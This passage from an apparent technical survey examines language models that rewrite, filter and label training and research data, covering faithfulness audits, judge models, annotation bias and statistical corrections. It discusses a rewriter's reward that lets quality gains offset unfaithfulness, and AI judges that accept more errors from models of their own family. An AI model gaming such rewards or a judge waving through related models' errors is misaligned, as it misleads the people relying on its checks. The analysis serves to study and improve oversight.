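MedGemma, which Google trained on medical material, did far worse than the general Gemma model of similar size, and the larger Qwen model did slightly worse than the smaller one. The judge rated Gemma and MedGemma almost equally, so its scores would not have predicted which one produced useful training text. A builder therefore has to test faithfulness and usefulness separately. The scores also overstate how well each model did, because they cover only its 5,000 rewrites with the highest medical-term density.

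With a million source pages, the advantage of rewriting mostly disappeared. Qwen's rewrites scored 63.47 ± 6.65, Gemma's 54.03 ± 6.41 and the original pages 57.16 ± 14.55. These scores are too close to rank. Qwen's rewrites combined with filtered originals scored highest, at 81.55 ± 7.16, and the team used this combination for the full corpus.

### The audit of 501 rewrites

To check the released corpus, Huang, Sun and colleagues drew 501 pairs of source and rewrite, 167 each from web pages, PDFs and Wikipedia. The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, compared the two texts in each pair and could flag invented facts, altered negation and changed clinical relations, such as a drug that treats a symptom being described as its cause. "Invented facts" meant a specific claim about the case that the source didn't support. The numbers of pairs below are calculated from the published rates.

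| Flag | Rate | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 9.0% | 45 |
| Altered negation | 1.6% | 8 |
| Changed clinical relations | 3.6% | 18 |
| Any of the three | 10.4% | 52 |

The team then read every pair flagged for invented facts. Most of the flags were correct, although the paper gives no exact count. The others were ambiguous cases or mistakes by the judge, which had flagged harmless explanations of concepts already in the source and fictional personal details that the prompt allowed.

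Two kinds of error recurred, although the prompt explicitly forbade both. When a thin or garbled source got past the gate, the rewriter sometimes made up a fluent clinical narrative. It also turned guarded statements into confident ones, and in one case reversed the meaning of a prescribing guideline.

The 9.0% applies only to the audited pairs, whose mix of sources differs from that of the whole corpus. Wikipedia supplied a third of the audited pairs but only about 0.2% of the 13.6 million rewrites, while web pages supplied about 87% of the rewrites. The paper doesn't break the flags down by source, but if the judge flagged web pages twice as often as the other two sources, the rate for the corpus would be nearer 13%. That difference is plausible, since the made-up narratives came from thin and noisy pages.

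### Why someone should read the unflagged pairs

The team measured the judge's precision by reading the pairs it flagged. Its recall also depends on how many of the 456 pairs it didn't flag for invention contain one, and the paper reports no human review of those. The review of flagged pairs would have given the same result even if the judge had missed half the inventions.

Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged pairs would fill this gap. Suppose 35 of the 45 flags were right and reviewers then read 150 unflagged pairs.

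| Inventions found in the 150 pairs | Estimated number missed in all 456 | Judge's recall | Rewrites with inventions, of 501 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 9 | 79% | 9% |
| 15 | 46 | 43% | 16% |

Even if a sample contained no inventions, the judge could still have missed up to about nine by the 3/n rule for error-free samples, so its recall could be as low as about 80%.

Reading unflagged pairs would also reveal failures that the judge had no flag for, such as omission and false certainty. Without an omission flag, the audit doesn't show how often the rewriter dropped medical facts. The team noticed false certainty only in pairs that the judge had marked as inventions. At least seven pairs were flagged only for negation or clinical relations, and the reported review didn't cover them.

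How much the errors matter depends on what the corpus is used for. A fictional patient whose drugs and symptoms fit together may do little harm to an encoder that learns to recognise drug names, and benchmarks for finding terms would hardly show the damage. But the rewrites are public, and a developer could use them to train a model that answers medical questions, where the errors could matter more.

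### DataOrchestra checks rewrites before training

DataOrchestra, by Huang, Wang and colleagues, checks rewrites at an earlier stage. The system centres on a planning model with 1.7 billion parameters, which decides whether to drop, clean or leave unchanged each passage of up to 1,024 tokens. To clean a passage, the model chooses among deleting lines, making surface repairs and adding explanation, and writes an instruction for each rewriting step.

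The planning model learned from about 300,000 examples, which the team produced as follows:

1. Qwen3-235B, acting as the teacher, drafts a rough plan for a passage.
2. Smaller models carry out the plan. Qwen3-4B does the rewriting.
3. Qwen3-235B, now acting as the verifier, compares each rewrite with the original. It checks for lost content, for false or invented statements and for leftover clutter.
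4. If a rewrite fails on any of these points, the verifier writes a more specific instruction, such as which table to rebuild, and Qwen3-4B tries again. It gets up to five attempts.
5. If every attempt fails, the team removes the step from the plan. They also remove steps that barely change the text.

A separate prompt has the verifier check deleted lines, and the team cancels the deletion if real content was among them.

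DataOrchestra's team can act on what its verifier finds, which is an advantage over FineMed's audit. But the verifier checks only the examples that train the planning model. When the finished system processes a corpus, no model compares its rewrites with their sources.

The team reports two failures from the finished system. In one, the planning model generated an instruction to improve the spacing between sections of a protein database entry. Qwen3-4B added the spacing but deleted the protein's entire amino-acid sequence, the most valuable part of the entry. The result read more smoothly than the original, so no later quality filter detected the loss. In the other, the line-deletion model removed every line of a page about lakes and gorges in France, when it should have removed only the repeated "ADD COMMENT" links.

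### Better models, and a thin human check

The team trained models of three sizes on web text that each method had processed, using 20 billion tokens for the two smaller sizes and 30 billion for the largest. The table gives average accuracy on 11 benchmarks.

| Training text | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | 37.63 | 39.87 | 44.79 |
| Filtered by rules | 38.83 | 40.71 | 45.41 |
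| ProX (filtering and line deletion) | 39.09 | 41.08 | 45.74 |
| RePro | 37.81 | 39.38 | 43.27 |
| REWIRE's method, with Qwen3-4B | 38.26 | 40.03 | 45.00 |
| DataOrchestra | 39.99 | 42.44 | 47.66 |

DataOrchestra came first at every size, and its lead over ProX grew from 0.9 to 1.9 points. The comparison disadvantages RePro and REWIRE, whose developers mix rewrites with original pages. DataOrchestra's output already includes original text because it leaves some passages untouched. When the team added well-filtered originals to all three at the smallest size, the gap narrowed, with DataOrchestra scoring 40.13 and the other two about 39.3.

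People reviewed a sample of the verifier's verdicts and agreed with over 83% of them. The paper doesn't report the sample size or whether the verifier tended to be too strict, which would discard good rewrites, or too lenient, which would let bad ones into the training examples. If both the people and the verifier passed 85% of rewrites, they would agree on 74.5% by chance, so 83% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.33.

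Allowing five attempts makes leniency more costly. Suppose a passage is so damaged that every rewrite of it contains an invention, and the verifier wrongly accepts such a rewrite with probability q. The chance that it accepts one of the five is

1 − (1 − q)⁵

If q is 10%, this is 41%. The real figure may be lower, because the verifier may repeat the same correct verdict and its instructions should help the rewriter improve. Still, people should separately check the rewrites that passed only on a late attempt.

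The team also had Qwen3-235B compare 700,000 documents before and after rewriting. The model found far fewer losses and factual errors in DataOrchestra's output than in RePro's or REWIRE's. People agreed with over 86% of a sample of these judgements, though the sample size is again unstated. This evidence is useful but biased towards DataOrchestra, because the same model had chosen the examples DataOrchestra learned from.

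### RePro, a rewriter trained to be faithful

Yu and Xiong (2025), in *RePro*, build faithfulness into the rewriter itself. They start with an open-weight model of 1 or 4 billion parameters and have it write eight versions of a page. They score each version and adjust the model so that it produces more text like the versions with the best scores. The score is

reward = 3 × (quality of rewrite − quality of source) + meaning + structure + length

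A separate model rates quality on a scale up to 5. The other three terms are each 1 or 0. The meaning term is 1 if BERTScore, a measure of similarity, is at least 0.65. The structure term is 1 if the rewrite keeps the source's layout, and the length term is 1 if the rewrite is at most 1.25 times as long as the source.

The weights let a one-point gain in quality make up for failing all three faithfulness tests, since such a rewrite earns 3 points, the same as an exact copy of the source. In practice, Yu and Xiong saw quality, meaning and structure improve together during training, while length stayed within bounds. The tests are coarse, though. Changing "no fever" to "fever" would hardly lower a long page's similarity to the source, and a rewrite loses no length point for being too short.

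Models were trained on equal parts of filtered originals and rewrites, then tested on 22 tasks, with scores scaled so that guessing gets 0. The rewrites raised the score from 19.0 to 21.7 for a model with 400 million parameters and from 35.4 to 36.7 for one with 2.8 billion. REWIRE's published rewrites, produced by a 70-billion-parameter model, gave scores of 20.1 and 35.6, respectively.

Faithfulness to the source doesn't reliably raise or lower benchmark scores. Dropping FineMed's three faithfulness terms lowered the smaller model's score from 21.7 to 19.5. This also removed the limits on length and layout, so the drop may have had little to do with false statements. It therefore doesn't necessarily contradict FinePhrase, where the rewriter with the most wrong equations produced the best student models. In DataOrchestra, a larger planning model gave slightly worse results than the standard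 one, and the team suspects that it put too much weight on preserving the original.

Yu and Xiong also measured, for 30,000 pages, how many of each page's key points its rewrite supported, omitted or contradicted. RePro's rewrites supported 95% of the key points and omitted far fewer than REWIRE's or WRAP's. This measures omissions, which FineMed's audit left out, but not false additions, so a rewrite that kept every key point and added a false one would get a perfect result.

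### When the judge and the rewriter are related

All the main models in DataOrchestra, including the teacher, verifier and rewriter, come from the Qwen3 family, and FineMed's rewriter and judge are also Qwen models. Models from one developer probably share much of their training data. If a rewriter and its judge have learned the same falsehood or misread the same kind of sentence, the judge will tend to approve the errors the rewriter makes most often.

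Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found this kind of leniency on questions with known answers. They tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, having models judge their own answers, answers from their own family and answers from other families. They measured the benefit as

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

The gain is the accuracy of the answers a judge accepts minus the accuracy of all the model's answers, so a rise from 70% to 80% is a gain of 10 points. Gains were smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged models from other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. The pattern was clear in Qwen3, the model family used in DataOrchestra. Even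 when judging other families, models accepted more wrong answers from those whose solutions resembled their own.

A judge from another family is therefore better, but its errors won't be independent of the rewriter's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially correlated among 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, and more so among the more accurate models. This weakens the case for adding a second judge. If two judges each miss 20% of inventions independently, only 4% get past both. If they miss the same ones, the second judge catches nothing more, even though the two would agree almost perfectly.

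These studies tested question answering. Checking a rewrite should be easier because the judge is given the source. A model needs no medical knowledge to detect that a source never mentions bed rest. The source helps less when the rewriter may add outside knowledge. DataOrchestra's verifier accepts additions that follow from "uncontroversial domain knowledge", so it must use its own knowledge to judge whether they are true. Lu and colleagues found that judging helped less with factual recall than with logic and mathematics, because checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as supplying it.

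Neither FineMed's audit nor DataOrchestra's checks used a second judge from another model family on the same pairs. FineMed's team had already used such a judge, Intellect-3, to choose a rewriter, so running it on the 501 audited pairs would have taken little extra work. People should read the pairs on which the two judges disagree and a random sample of those both accept. Some checks need no model. For example, a script that lists the numbers and long strings found in only one version would have caught the missing protein sequence.

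## Research datasets with model labels, and the false findings that hidden errors produce

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether hostile posts are more common in forum B than in forum A. In fact, 20% of posts in each forum are hostile. An annotator model finds 80% of the hostile posts in both forums, but it wrongly flags 5% of the other posts in A and 15% of those in B, where friends insult each other for fun.

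| | Forum A | Forum B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Hostile posts | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Hostile posts that the model flags | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Other posts that the model flags | 400 | 1,200 |
| All flagged posts | 2,000 | 2,800 |

The researcher would report hostility rates of 20% and 28%, a gap of 8 points that doesn't exist. The usual 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 6.8 to 9.2 points, and labelling more posts would narrow the interval around the wrong number.

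An ordinary check would not reveal the problem. The model labels 92% of posts correctly in A and 84% in B, or 88% overall, with a kappa of 0.65. It also gets the rate of hostile posts in A exactly right, because it happens to miss 400 hostile posts there and wrongly flag 400 others.

If p is the true rate in a group, then

reported rate = p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

When recall and the false-positive rate are the same in both groups, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by (recall − false-positive rate). These errors shrink a real gap but can't create one. With 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 7.5. When the error rates differ between groups, they can create a gap, hide it or reverse it. Suppose 20% of the posts in A and 10% of those in B are hostile, and recall is 80% in both groups, but the false-positive rate is 5% in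 A and 15% in B. The model would label 20% of the posts in A and 21.5% of those in B as hostile, so B would look slightly worse than A.

*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) shows that a simple regression on model labels gives unbiased estimates only if the model's errors average zero for every combination of the variables that the researcher compares. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a model with 95% accuracy can bias a result. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three open-weight models, each with 7 billion parameters, on labelling the stance of 280 tweets about abortion. All three were biased towards neutral labels under each of four prompting methods. The test covered one topic on one platform, so it can't establish a general tendency. But if one side of a debate states its views more guardedly than the other, a model with this bias will undercount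 that side.

### How often model labels change a conclusion

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often errors in model labels lead to wrong findings. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another until a result looks significant, but most of the study concerns honest researchers.

The study collected 37 annotation tasks from 21 social science datasets that already had human or objectively correct labels. The tasks included labelling the stance of tweets, the ideology of party manifestos and the politeness of online requests. Eighteen models labelled the texts. Sixteen were open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and two were closed, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each task had five to seven prompts, 199 in total, and the models produced 13 million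 labels for about 145,000 texts.

The team then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label is more common in one part of a dataset than in another. One example is whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. About half the hypotheses split the texts by recorded facts such as the author's sex, and the rest by whether a keyword appeared. For each hypothesis, the team fitted

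log(P / (1 − P)) = α + βx

where P is the probability that a text has the label, and x is 1 in one group and 0 in the other. They fitted this once with the human labels and once with the labels from each combination of model and prompt, about 1.4 million times in all.

Model labels could lead to a false finding (a significant difference that the human labels don't show), a missed difference, or a reversed one. Statisticians call these Type I, Type II and Type S errors. The overall risk is

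(false findings + missed differences + reversed differences) / 2

The first term is a share of the hypotheses with no real difference, and the other two are shares of the hypotheses with a real difference, so both kinds of hypothesis count equally.

| Annotator | Overall risk | False findings | Missed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.3% | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% |
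| Llama-3.1-70B | 31.6% | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 31.5% | 26.3% | 32.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 31.8% | 26.9% | 32.4% | 4.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 33.2% | 26.8% | 34.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 31.2% | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% |
| Random labels | 52.6% | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% |

The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest about half the time, hardly better than random labels. (The paper's closing recommendations give 27% and 47%, which don't match its detailed results.) The best open-weight models matched GPT-4o. Larger models missed and reversed fewer differences, but they didn't reliably produce fewer false findings. The false-finding rate was almost the same for the 1-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

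Even when the model labels led to the right conclusion, the size of the difference was off by 41 to 77% on average, depending on the model.

The risk also varied between tasks. With Llama-3.1-70B, it was 4% for detecting humour and 62% for judging factuality. Good agreement with human labels lowered the risk but didn't remove it. On one task about essays, some labels had an F1 of 93% and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. When Baumann and colleagues replaced correct labels with random errors until the F1 matched a model's, the random errors often did less damage than the model's own, which suggests many of the models' errors were systematic.

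They found no link between the risk and how well human annotators agreed. This is weak evidence because the team had removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so all but five of the tasks with a known agreement score showed perfect agreement.

Many of these errors are less serious than an error rate of one in three suggests. If a difference has a p-value of 0.04 with human labels and 0.06 with model labels, the study counts it as missed, although the two estimates may be nearly identical. The risk of a wrong conclusion reached almost 70% for results close to the threshold of 0.05. The study also tested whether the two estimates differed by more than chance would explain. The estimates did so in 58 to 66% of the wrong conclusions, depending on the model, so over a third of the errors could be differences that matter little. The reversed findings are more serious, and even the best models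 produced them for about 4% of real differences.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. *Benchmark Illusion* reports that frontier models still disagree widely in their labels, so a researcher's choice of model can affect the result.

### A different prompt can give a different finding

Baumann and colleagues also examined how a researcher could change the findings by choosing the model and prompt after seeing the results. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it for 98.1% of the hypotheses, and at least one reversed it for about 68%.

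The team repeated the exercise with only the seven best models, five of them open-weight, because a reviewer might object to a model with one billion parameters. False findings were still possible for 69.7% of hypotheses, missed differences for 68.1% and reversals for 19.9%. Requiring two prompts to give the same wrong result with the same model lowered these figures only to 59.0%, 61.4% and 13.3%. Confirming a finding with a second prompt therefore gives limited protection against these errors.

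Trying every combination of model and prompt is more informative. Seven models with five prompts each give 35 chances of a false finding. If these were independent, each with a probability of about 27%, almost every hypothesis without a real difference would produce at least one false finding, but about 30% of them produced none. A finding that holds for every reasonable combination is safer than one that depends on a single prompt, but it could still be wrong because models can make the same error. If they all mislabelled banter as hostility, the false gap between the forums would appear with every model and prompt.

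Baumann and colleagues report that prompt choices account for less than 1% of the variation in wrong conclusions that their regression explains. Wording may still matter, because the regression explained just 15% of the total variation and recorded only whether a prompt contained examples and whether it was short or detailed. F1 differed by more than 10 percentage points on average between the best and worst prompts for a task.

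An honest researcher can also unintentionally choose a prompt for its results, such as by rewording it until the labels "look right". *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* compares this to p-hacking. The simplest defence is to choose the prompt using a hand-labelled set before comparing any groups, and then report every combination tried.

### What three datasets checked

Readers can judge labels only if researchers report how they checked them. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined descriptions of 2,667 human annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language processing from 2018 to 2025. The papers frequently reported how annotators were recruited and how much text they labelled. They often omitted agreement scores, annotator training and how disagreements were settled, especially when the annotators were evaluating models. Reporting has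 improved over time but remains uneven.

Baumann and colleagues provide the best available figure on the validation of model labels. They reviewed 93 papers that test language models as annotators or advise on using them. Of the 85 that recommended such models, at least under some conditions, 48 (56%) did not address validation.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues also relied on a model, the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract details from the papers. Its agreement with the final human labels (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.606) was slightly higher than the agreement between two people (0.585). But the hand-labelled set contains only 72 annotation tasks, too few to show whether the model misses reported agreement scores more often in some kinds of paper, which would create a false gap like the one between the forums.

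*DSEBench* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is a collection for testing dataset search engines. The team had GLM-3-Turbo judge 337,976 search results on how relevant each dataset was to the query and how similar it was to an example the user had supplied. The team doesn't say whether this model is open-weight. When people checked 3,378 of the results by hand, they found that the model was accurate 73% of the time on relevance and 69% on similarity. The team then used simple rules to remove suspicious labels, such as discarding a result that the model called relevant although it contained few words from the query. This raised accuracy to more than 85% for both relevance and similarity.

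This is a proper check against human judgement, and it led the team to fix a problem. But the rules kept only 36% of the results, and they tend to discard relevant datasets that describe their subject in different words from the query. The remaining labels are more accurate partly because these hard cases are gone, and a search engine trained on them may learn to rely too much on matching words. The test set is unaffected because students labelled it by hand.

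Shi and colleagues did not clean another set of labels, which record what parts of a dataset's description make it similar to the example. They considered these labels fairly accurate and the overall pattern close to the human one. Yet people marked the title as a sign of similarity in 83% of similar results, while the model did so in 29%. The search results that people labelled differ somewhat from those the model labelled, but hardly enough to explain such a gap.

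*Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used models to check other models. Its dataset contains 4,312 tweets, labelled by crowdworkers and six models for how long the person tweeting will stay in the city they tweeted from. Qwen 2.5, the only open-weight model of the six, had a kappa of 0.17, and the closed GPT5-mini had 0.19. Yu and colleagues excluded both as low-quality annotators.

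Those scores measure agreement with the other models, not with people. They show that Qwen 2.5 and GPT5-mini gave unusual answers, but not whether those answers were worse. The two highest-scoring models, at 0.53 and 0.56, were both Gemini models, which probably share some errors.

The four remaining models' combined labels matched the human labels on only 36% of tweets. Given how often each side used each label, chance would produce about 46%, so kappa is about −0.17. In the most common disagreement, covering 32% of tweets, people labelled the expected stay as less than a day and the models labelled it as more than a month. Yu and colleagues acknowledge large discrepancies, and they sorted the conflicts by cause, rejected some labels and discarded unclear tweets. But they don't report how well the labels from Qwen 2.5 or GPT5-mini matched the human ones. The human labels have a similar weakness,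 because the team repeatedly removed the least reliable crowdworker until agreement reached 0.6. The final agreement of 0.68 is therefore partly a product of the procedure.

*Auto-Features* (Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of British car adverts in which phrases are linked to entries in the manufacturer's list of features for that car. More than 40 students did the first round of linking, and the closed model Gemini 3.6 Flash later repeated it. On a subset of 1,301 phrases, the model agreed with the students about as well (a kappa of 0.68) as they did with each other (0.64). The team then used the model's answers as a reference for scoring the students.

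A rule fixed in advance flagged annotators only if they did badly when compared with both the model and other students. Few students had labelled the same phrases, and the rule flagged nobody. Ventirozos and colleagues still removed two annotators who had done badly against the model alone, and replaced their 30 records with the model's labels.

This looks circular, because the model was used both to decide whose labels counted and to supply the replacements. The team responds that people reviewed every affected record and found that both annotators had misunderstood the task. That response is convincing for the decision to remove the two annotators. One of the records linked the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a leather steering wheel, which a person can see is wrong without a model. The 30 records are also only about 0.6% of the total.

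The review provides much less evidence about the other annotators, because anyone who made the same mistakes as the model would have scored well and not been reviewed. After the replacement, agreement between people and the model rose from 0.687 to 0.693, but this isn't evidence of better labels, because the team had removed annotators for disagreeing with the model.

Older Gemini models had marked the phrases before the students saw them and had helped to rank the features offered as possible matches. Schroeder and colleagues found that such suggestions can pull people towards a model's answers. Ventirozos and colleagues also refined the model's prompt on the same 1,301 phrases they used to measure its agreement with people, which probably inflated the measured agreement a little.

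Two closed models from other companies also checked 1,445 of the links. Claude Fable 5.2 rejected 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra 2.3%. This is good evidence that few links are plainly wrong, but the check did not cover missing links. The most informative next step would be to have someone who knows cars label a random sample from all the annotators, without seeing the earlier labels. The sample should include plenty of phrases with several links, because exact agreement between the model and the students was 82% when the students had chosen no feature but only 14% when they had chosen four or more.

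### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide whether a model is good enough to stand in for a human annotator. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 texts. The test sets one annotator aside and asks, for each text, whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the remaining annotators. It then calculates

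d = share of texts where the annotator does at least as well − share where the model does at least as well

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

Here n is the number of texts and s is the standard deviation of the text-by-text differences. The allowance ε reflects the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 when the alternative is a crowdworker, 0.15 for a skilled annotator and 0.2 for an expert. The model "wins" against an annotator if d is significantly below ε. The test repeats this for every annotator, with a correction for multiple comparisons, and the model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

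Suppose that on 100 texts, the model and an expert do equally well on 80, the expert does better on 15 and the model does better on 5. Then d is 0.95 − 0.85, or 0.10, and s is about 0.44. With an ε of 0.2, t is about −2.3 and the model wins, although it is significantly worse than the expert on the same data. With an ε of 0.1, t is 0 and the model doesn't win. A pass means that the model is good enough for the price, so any report of a pass should state ε.

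Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, two of them open-weight. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o passed on six of the eight datasets without images. Of the open-weight models, a small version of Llama 3.1 passed on three and a small version of Mistral passed on one. This compares small open models with large closed ones, so it doesn't show that open-weight models are worse in general.

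The test improves on an arbitrary cut-off for kappa because it compares the model with real annotators, but it doesn't prevent false differences between groups. The model used on the forums labels about 88% of posts correctly, which may well be as good as one annotator, so it could pass and still create the false gap. Running the test separately for each forum would help, but with an ε of 0.1 or 0.2, a model could still pass even if its errors shifted one group's rate by several points.

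Baumann and colleagues compared the test with their own results on five tasks. On four of them, models that scored better on a related measure from the test tended to lead to fewer wrong conclusions. Passing the test still didn't guarantee a correct conclusion.

### Correcting the rate in forum B

If the goal is a rate or a difference between groups, the researcher can estimate the model's bias from a random hand-labelled sample and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) call this approach prediction-powered inference. For a rate, the formula is

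corrected rate = F − (f − h)

F is the model's rate over the whole dataset, f is its rate in the hand-labelled sample and h is the human rate in that sample.

Suppose someone labels 500 more random posts from forum B. On average, 100 will be hostile, and the model will flag 80 of them. It will also flag 60 of the other 400, so the share it flags, f, is 140 out of 500, or 28%. The share labelled hostile, h, is 20%. The corrected rate is 0.28 − (0.28 − 0.20), or 20%, which matches the true rate.

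The researcher has to make this correction separately for each forum. The model's bias averages 4 points across the two forums, and subtracting 4 points from each rate would give 16% and 24%, so the false gap would stay the same at 8 points.

The price is a wider interval. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the 95% interval as

corrected rate ± 1.96 × √(v / n + w / N)

where v is the variance of (model label − human label), w is the variance of the model's labels, n is the number of hand-labelled posts and N the number of others. In forum B, v is 0.154, w is 0.202, n is 500 and N is 10,000. With hand labels alone, the quantity under the root is the variance of the human labels, 0.16, divided by 500.

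| Method | Forum A | Forum B |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels alone | 20% ± 0.8 | 28% ± 0.9 |
| 500 hand labels alone | 20% ± 3.5 | 20% ± 3.5 |
| Correction | 20% ± 2.6 | 20% ± 3.5 |
| Correction with tuning | 20% ± 2.4 | 20% ± 2.9 |

In forum B, the basic correction is no more precise than ignoring the model altogether, because the model makes so many errors there. *PPI++* (2023) introduced the tuned version, which gives the model's labels less weight when they are less useful:

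tuned rate = h + λ × (F − f)

Setting λ to 0 uses only the hand labels, and setting it to 1 gives the basic correction. The best value is about 0.7 in forum A and 0.5 in forum B. With λ at 0.5, the model's 10,000 labels in forum B add about as much information as 230 extra hand labels.

After the tuned correction, the estimated gap between the forums is 0 ± 3.8 points, so a true gap would have to be roughly 4 points or more to stand out. Halving that margin would take about four times as many hand labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for calculating in advance how many are needed. It warns that planning a study as if model labels were human ones leads to samples that are too small.

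Design-based supervised learning, introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), applies the same idea to individual texts. In its simplest form, each hand-labelled text gets the value

model label + (human label − model label) / π

where π is the probability that the text was chosen for hand-labelling, and every other text keeps its model label. If the researcher picks each of the 10,000 posts in forum B with a probability of 5%, a wrongly flagged post in the sample counts as 1 − 20 = −19, and a missed one as 0 + 20 = 20. On average, the sample contains 60 posts of the first kind and 20 of the second, so the total is 2,800 − 1,200 + 400 = 2,000, or 20% again. These values make no sense for a single post, but they give the right average and can go into a regression. Researchers can also sample some kinds of text more heavily, as long as they know each π and none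 is zero.

Both methods work however bad the model is, but only if the hand-labelled sample is random, or has known sampling probabilities, and comes from the same population as the rest of the data. The human labels also have to be correct, since any systematic error in them passes into the result. For prediction-powered inference, the researcher also can't have developed the prompt on the same sample. Both methods correct the estimate but leave the labels unchanged. A published dataset still contains 1,200 harmless posts marked as hostile, so it should include the hand-labelled sample to let later users make their own corrections.

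Baumann and colleagues tested 21 combinations of sampling, correction and model choice, with 25 to 1,000 human labels. Using only model labels, or simply replacing some of them with human ones, gave false findings for 30 to 38% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. Design-based supervised learning lowered this rate considerably. A related method, which picks texts for hand-labelling where the model seems likely to be wrong, lowered it to the intended 5% with 100 human labels. However, the corrections also raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points.

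The best remedy on average was to drop the model labels. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk was about 20%, lower than with any method that used a model. With 100 human labels, false findings fell to around 10%, but a sample that small rarely reveals any effect. If the true rates were 20% and 30%, a comparison of 50 texts from each group would detect the difference only about one time in five. Baumann and colleagues found that labels from a strong model can still lower the risk when researchers can get very few human labels. Someone with a few hundred interview excerpts is usually better off labelling all of them by hand.

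## How a curating model's preferences pass into later models

A filter's preference does limited damage if a builder applies it once. FineWeb-Edu, for instance, gained history and lost recipes in a single step. But models trained on filtered text may then filter or write the text used to train later models. Small shifts in the dataset each round can then accumulate in one direction, which is called drift.

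### Selecting from one's own selection

Take a pool of texts, half in a formal style and half in a conversational one. A filter keeps 60% of the formal texts and 40% of the conversational ones, so 60% of its selection is formal. A builder then trains a model on the selection, has it generate a new pool with the same proportions and applies the same filter again. Each round multiplies the ratio of formal to conversational texts by 60/40, or 1.5, so

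ratio after n rounds = 1.5ⁿ

After five rounds, formal texts outnumber conversational ones by 7.6 to 1 and make up 88% of the selection, even though the filter kept the same share of conversational texts, two in five, in every round.

The outcome is different if half of every new pool is fresh text with an equal mix of styles. When a share p of the pool is formal, the formal share of the selection is

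s = 0.6p / (0.6p + 0.4(1 − p))

and the formal share of the next pool is 0.5 × s + 0.5 × 0.5.

| Round | Selection, no fresh text | Selection, half fresh text | Next pool, half fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 55% |
| 2 | 69% | 65% | 57% |
| 3 | 77% | 67% | 58% |
| 5 | 88% | 68% | 59% |
| 10 | 98% | 69% | 59% |

With fresh text, the pool settles at about 59% formal and the selection at about 69%, so the drift stops but the original balance isn't restored. The fresh text also has to be free of the filter's preference, and new web pages may not be if earlier models wrote some of them.

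Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved a more general version of this result. In their setting, a model generates K samples and a person picks one of them, with

probability of picking x = e^r(x) / (sum of e^r over the K samples)

where r(x), the reward, measures how much the person likes x. The next model trains on the picks. If it trains on nothing else, the average reward rises towards the highest level that the first model could reach, and variation in reward disappears. Anything the person likes even slightly less than the best eventually vanishes.

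A small K slows the process because no kind of sample can become more than K times as common in one round. If people chose between two texts at a time and preferred the formal one in 60% of mixed pairs, the formal share after one round would be 55% instead of 60%.

The proof assumes that the person's taste never changes, that the reward has an upper limit and that each new model reproduces its training data perfectly. Real models don't, so the result predicts the direction in which models shift better than the speed. Ferbach and colleagues also proved that a loop stays within a fixed distance of the real data if picked samples make up less than 1/K of each training set, where K is the number of samples in each choice. With four samples to choose from, the limit is a quarter. Even then, the average reward ends up higher than in the real data.

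They tested the theory by retraining an image model ten times on its own curated output, starting from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. When selection favoured pictures that a classifier took for airplanes, the model collapsed to producing airplanes. In another run, selection favoured pictures of any class that the classifier was confident about. The classes still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. FineWeb-Edu's loss of recipes was a similar side effect. When two thirds of each training set was real pictures, the classes stayed about equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

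*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops the assumption that preferences are fixed and adds a text experiment using the small language model GPT-2 and a collection of news items. Real data makes the training loop more stable there too, but the preferences can change as the model changes.

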